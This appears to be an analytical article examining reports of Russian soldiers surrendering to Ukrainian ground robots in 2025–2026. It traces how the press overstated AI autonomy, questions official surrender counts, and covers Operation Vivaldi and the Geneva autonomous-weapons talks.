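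Russia was that opponent, and the talks collapsed shortly before five in the morning on 21 November after an all-night session failed to overcome its objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in *The Guardian*. In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, Ziegler (2026) also writes that the delegates couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban and settled for one "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may impose no legal obligations. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

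Russia had said in September that existing law fully covers these weapons, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control. Russia is right that existing law protects a soldier who surrenders to a machine. But that law doesn't specify how reliably a weapon has to recognise his surrender, and leaving control to each state lets every army set its own standard.

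Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires Russia and Ukraine to check whether any new weapon would be unlawful. They carry out these reviews themselves and don't have to publish the results.

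## How the footage was received and what captures followed

The footage soon came to illustrate autonomous weapons, although a person operated the January robot. Al Jazeera's *What do Ukraine’s robot soldiers mean for the future of warfare?* (2026) opens with the three Russians, then turns to AI that could make battlefield decisions. The article mentions only much further down that a person has so far stayed in control of Ukraine's ground robots.

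### Ukrainian officials and the technology press

The capture was advertising for DevDroid, whose slogan about robots at the front and safe people described what it sells. Mylovanov made a broader claim in a post that Tangermann reproduced: "This is how Ukraine fights in 2026". A robot hauling water would have been a more typical example, since only a handful of captures by ground robot are publicly known.

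Defence minister Fedorov was more interested in prisoner exchanges. According to Khomenko, he said of Russians who had surrendered to drones that winter, "Each such prisoner is an opportunity to bring our defenders home."

Ukraine also wants to show Western partners that its outnumbered army can stay in the fight, Varenikova writes in *Killer robots are coming, and the battlefield will never look the same*, an April 2026 article for The New York Times. It wants to promote its arms industry too, and Zelenskyy hopes to sell Ukrainian systems abroad or trade them for weapons the country needs. These aims help explain why such footage reaches the public, though they don't mean the January footage is false.

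Western technology writers mostly treated the video as a marvel. Tangermann wrote only that it "appears to show" a surrender, and he called the front "a weird laboratory for modern warfare". He also wrote that a Ukrainian medical battalion had asked for the robot to evacuate wounded soldiers, but that sounds like DevDroid's Maul evacuation robot rather than the tracked machine-gun turret in the video.

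Hambling, writing for Forbes, used the surrender to criticise American procurement. The US Army tested a remote-controlled vehicle with machine guns in 1985 and sent armed robots to Iraq in the 2000s, but never used them in combat. It cancelled its latest robotic combat vehicle in 2025, when one official complained that each would cost almost $3 million. That is about a hundred times the price Hambling gives for a DevDroid robot. The comparison favours the Droid because the American vehicle was much heavier, but he is right that Ukraine was using armed robots in battle while the United States was still looking for one to buy.

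### How the wording changed

DevDroid says its software detects and tracks people. Tangermann's claim that the robot uses AI "to autonomously identify targets" is close to that description. By May, Al Jazeera described footage said to show Russians captured by a robot "using artificial intelligence", which suggests that the software took the prisoners, but nobody has reported that the operator had it switched on.

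Al Jazeera's introduction described AI as "on the cusp of making battlefield decisions". Dawat Media 24's repost, *What Do Ukraine’s Robot Soldiers Mean for the Future of Warfare?*, went further, describing AI as on the cusp of "making independent lethal decisions without direct human input". The account of the three Russians still comes directly after this introduction, so a reader could easily conclude that they had surrendered to a machine that was deciding for itself whether to kill them.

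The same two articles describe audible orders. Al Jazeera says the men followed "the orders being blasted at them", and Dawat Media 24 added "from a loudspeaker". Some accounts from January mention commands, but none mentions a voice or a loudspeaker. Al Jazeera's writer may have seen a version of the video with sound, so the orders can't be ruled out. But the article also puts the men in an alley instead of a yard and has them crouch instead of lie down, which makes its account less reliable. The loudspeaker looks like an editor's guess at where the orders came from.

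Varenikova reports that in March 2026 the army carried out more than 9,000 missions with ground vehicles carrying explosives, machine guns or other weapons. That would be almost 300 a day. But the defence ministry's total for March was 9,072, and Ukrinform describes those as supply and evacuation missions. Varenikova was almost certainly given the same figure with the wrong description.

Zelenskyy exaggerated the same statistics in a different way. He said that "lives were saved more than 22,000 times" in three months because robots had gone into dangerous areas in place of soldiers, Kottasová and colleagues report. This counts every mission as a life saved, which would be true only if each mission would otherwise have killed someone.

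### Analysts, critics and the Russian side

Military analysts paid more attention to the 2025 Kharkiv capture than to the January footage, perhaps because the Kharkiv brigade had explained what it did. James Mingus, a retired general and formerly the US Army's second most senior officer, and Lieutenant Colonel Maggie Harris wrote about the Kharkiv capture for the Modern War Institute in February 2026. They called it a glimpse into the future of warfare, according to the drone news site DroneXL. They also argued that constant drone surveillance causes "anticipatory anxiety", a dread that persists when no drone is in sight. This reasonably explains why soldiers worn down by flying drones might surrender. It gives less support to the idea that ground robots are especially frightening, since a soldier may not see one until it reaches his position.

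Zelenskyy's claim in April that unmanned systems had taken a position by themselves drew a more cautious response. RAND's commentary treats the event as a milestone but warns against reading too much into it. Infantry can climb, jump and wade where wheels and tracks can't go, and autonomy in ground robots is so far limited to narrow tasks such as highlighting enemy positions. Remote operation also doesn't greatly reduce the number of people an army needs, because each robot still has an operator. This seems to conflict with Biletskyi's hope of needing 30% fewer infantry, but both can be true if the soldiers move from trenches to control rooms.

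Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, expected "a furious debate" about whether robots are the future of war. In RUSI's *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, he doubts that they can hold territory, and compares using them this way to sending tanks without infantry. Robots have a similar problem with prisoners, since somebody has to come and take charge of them.

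Critics told Al Jazeera they were worried about human control. Anna Nadibaidze, who studies international politics at the University of Southern Denmark, wants more debate about weapons that keep a person "in the loop", and asks whether that person has "enough time and space" to exercise judgement. The January operator apparently did, as three men walked slowly out of a house, but an operator watching three or four sectors for alerts might not.

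Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, pointed out that outsiders often have to rely on an army's account of how much a human was involved. This applies to the January footage, where the main evidence that a person operated the robot is DevDroid's statement that the mission was completed remotely. His other warning, that war may become too fast for people to take part in, fits the footage less well because the Droid moved at about the pace of a brisk walk.

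Neither Russian officials nor the military bloggers who often criticise the army's command are known to have reacted to the January footage. Their silence doesn't confirm the video, since Russian commentators had little to dispute and no reason to spread a story about three anonymous infantrymen surrendering at an unnamed place. They did respond to larger operations later in the year.

### Which surrender came first

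Ukraine had attacked with robots alone more than a year before the January surrender. On 20 December 2024, a spokesman for the National Guard's Khartiia Brigade announced an assault near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, by dozens of flying and ground robots, including ground robots armed with machine guns. He didn't say when it had happened, according to The Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*, and nobody reported any prisoners.

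The 3rd Assault Brigade claimed in July 2025 that "for the first time in history, occupiers have surrendered to the ground robots", as quoted in Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces use ground robots to seize enemy position, capture Russian soldiers*. No earlier case has surfaced, so the claim holds for ground robots, but flying drones had been leading Russians into captivity since 2022. The brigade's robots in Kharkiv region carried explosives but no gun, and the prisoners followed a flying drone to Ukrainian lines.

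Several writers overstated how new the January footage was. Hambling knew of earlier surrenders to ground robots but thought this was the first on video. A Lowy Institute article called it probably the first recorded surrender to a remotely driven ground robot. But on 9 July 2025 the 3rd Brigade had published video of a surrender to its own robots, according to a caption in The Kyiv Independent (2025). Those robots were also remotely piloted. Another Lowy Institute article had described that surrender in 2025.

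The January footage is the first known video of soldiers surrendering to a ground robot armed with a gun. It may not show the first such surrender, since DevDroid mentions others without giving dates.

Zelenskyy said in a speech to arms workers in mid-April 2026 that, for the first time in the war, "an enemy position was taken exclusively by unmanned platforms", and that its occupiers had surrendered without any Ukrainian infantry or losses. He didn't name the operation. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggested he meant the Khartiia assault, which it dated to December 2025, though the assault apparently took place a year earlier. That assault doesn't fit his description well, because the soldiers who went in to secure the position found Russian corpses, and nobody reported a surrender.

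Varenikova connects the speech to the Kharkiv capture, which is a much better match because it involved two prisoners, no Ukrainian losses and no infantry in the fighting. The April announcement was therefore most likely a second announcement of that 2025 capture, and there is no good evidence that anyone surrendered to a robot in an "April operation". RAND's headline that robots "just" captured a position would mislead readers about when the capture happened.

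Other retellings mixed the events together. The robot that frightened the two men in Kharkiv region was a small wheeled cart full of mines, with no camera, but We Are The Mighty's *No Boots, No Problem* (2026) invites readers to picture armed robots rolling into the trench with "turrets scanning, machine guns ready". The passage appears beneath an image credited to DevDroid.

Zelenskyy's claim, as worded, is also too strong. 404 Media reported that the Khartiia assault had already used machines to take a position before soldiers arrived. According to Euromaidan Press, infantry also entered the Kharkiv treeline, but only after the surrender. The Kharkiv region capture was new because the defenders surrendered to machines and survived.

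### The winter count

Fedorov announced that more than 100 Russians had laid down their weapons during the winter of 2026 "thanks to the work of unmanned units". He described drone pilots filming the men and escorting them to Ukrainian positions, so the count seems to consist mainly of surrenders to flying drones. Khomenko lists the January capture as an example, but it isn't clear that Fedorov counted it. Khomenko also lists the 158th Brigade's five prisoners, two of whom persuaded the other three to come out after being captured themselves, so the total may include surrenders that unmanned units only partly brought about.

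The ministry published no list of places, dates or units, and nobody outside Ukraine has checked the total. The number is modest, which makes it easier to believe. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces alone flew more than 339,000 missions in December 2025. If the next two months were similar, there was about one surrender for every 10,000 flights.

DroneXL gives a higher figure, crediting the "I Want to Live" programme with more than 4,000 surrenders guided by drones. That is hard to reconcile with a defence minister's decision to announce 100 in one winter. It looks like a misreporting of the 4,300 requests for information on how to surrender that officials had counted by December 2022.

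Individual announcements fit Fedorov's description of small groups surrendering to flying drones. In February 2025, nine Russians on the Pokrovsk front surrendered to a drone with a loudspeaker after a days-long operation to destroy their positions and exhaust them, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Nine Russians surrender to drone with loudspeaker operated by Ukrainian paratroopers* (2025). In March 2026, the 47th Mechanised Brigade said its drones had captured four soldiers in Sumy region, according to Khomenko's *Ukrainian Drones Force Four Russian Soldiers to Surrender*.

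| Announced | Prisoners | What they faced | Source of the number | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 9 | Flying drone with loudspeaker | 25th Airborne Brigade | None known |
| July 2025 | 2 | Explosive ground robots, flying drones | 3rd Assault Brigade | Reporters used the brigade's footage and interviewed its commanders |
| January 2026 | 3 | Droid TW-7.62, probably a flying drone | DevDroid | None known |
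| After winter 2026 | Over 100 | Mainly flying drones | Fedorov | None known |
| March 2026 | 4 | Flying drones | 47th Mechanised Brigade | None known |
| September 2026 | 4 or 5 | Machine gun on a ground robot, flying drones, scouts | 131st Reconnaissance Battalion | None known |
| September 2026 | Over 250 | Encirclement by Ukrainian forces | 3rd Army Corps | CNN could not verify it |

Before the large operation in September, ground robots played a clear part in only three of these cases, which produced nine or ten prisoners in total. The 131st battalion's men surrendered during the winter, so Fedorov may have counted them as well. Flying drones took part in at least two of the three cases, and probably in the January surrender too. No published case shows a ground robot taking prisoners without help from a flying drone or nearby soldiers.

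### The 250 prisoners of Operation Vivaldi

Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive in the north of Donetsk region, produced by far the most prisoners. It included the Lyman sector, where the January surrender probably took place. Biletskyi announced on 28 September 2026 that his corps had captured more than 250 Russians. *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water*, NV's interview with the corps' chief of staff, places all the captures in the operation's third phase, while the broadcaster 24 Kanal spreads them over three phases. The total is more than twice the number of prisoners Fedorov had credited to drone units along the whole front in a winter.

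Robots were part of the offensive. Biletskyi said that in one assault his troops airdropped robots with heavy guns more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines, where they could attack from an unexpected direction. Kottasová and Vlasova report that the operators stayed in command centres deep in Ukrainian territory. The Ukrainians also used "Trojan" armoured personnel carriers packed with explosives.

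In a published interview with NV, the chief of staff, Lieutenant Colonel Petro Horbatenko, explained the surrenders differently and didn't mention robots. "Most importantly, they were completely surrounded," he said. The Russians had no food or water, and some units had fired on each other over a tin of meat. Their commanders kept telling them they were safely in the rear and should ignore the gunfire. Whole units then surrendered with their officers.

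Militarnyi's *3rd Army Corps Captured Over 250 Prisoners During Operation Vivaldi* (2026) lists drone pilots and artillerymen among the prisoners. These troops usually work some way behind the infantry, so their capture supports Horbatenko's account of an encirclement. A week later, the German regional newspaper Walsroder Zeitung reported in the headline of *Ukraine-Krieg* (2026) that "Trojan" tanks and combat robots had forced the Russians to capitulate.

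Vivaldi is better described as a conventional encirclement in which robots took part. The robots may well have helped to complete it, and hungry men who heard a gun firing behind them would have realized that their commanders were lying. But no one has said how many of the 250, if any, surrendered to a robot, and the video shows Ukrainian soldiers guarding them.

Horbatenko said there would have been more prisoners if Russian forces didn't try to kill their own men when they saw them surrendering. He offered no figures, though other Ukrainian units have made the same accusation. The Russian bloggers' complaints about supplies support his account of the hunger, but not the total.

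### Failures and deaths

Ukrainian units choose which footage to publish, and a surrender makes a better video than a robot that fails to reach its target. The attack by 28 robots near Lyman in November 2026 is a rare example of a reported failure. The news came from Russian Telegram channels, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. The channels counted two robots with automatic grenade launchers, 18 with two anti-tank launchers each, and eight built to blow themselves up. They said Russian forces had repelled the attack, but called it worrying.

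Those channels have their own reasons to report a victory, though Axe accepts that the Russian drones won. The channels named the 3rd Army Corps as the attacker. The corps had released the video of its long column of prisoners only weeks before, and would presumably have released another if the robots had brought back even three Russians.

Harmless failures do sometimes become public. *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border* (Mukhina, 2026) describes how two local cyclists stopped in November and pulled the robot out with a rope. A brigade would be less likely to post footage on its channel of a robot getting stuck while three men were trying to surrender to it.

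Some successes also go unpublished, at least for a time. Zinkevych told Varenikova that the army kept news of the Kharkiv assault secret because other units were trying similar tactics. The number of prisoners taken with ground robots could therefore be higher than nine or ten. The robots' success rate can't be calculated, because the defence ministry's monthly count leaves out armed missions, and nobody publishes how many Russians have met an armed robot or how many of them tried to surrender.

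The most serious omission concerns Russian soldiers who died in a later robot attack. In late February 2026, about a month after DevDroid released its footage, the Khartiia Corps attacked a school in Kupiansk where Russian soldiers were storing ammunition. Lieutenant Andrii Kopach, who planned the assault, described it to Varenikova. The robots set out at night in a snowstorm. One fired rockets to force the Russians back from the windows, and two others drove up to or into the building and exploded. The building collapsed on at least nine men. One crawled out, and an FPV drone killed him. In the published account, Kopach doesn't say whether the man was armed or wounded, or made any sign of giving up.
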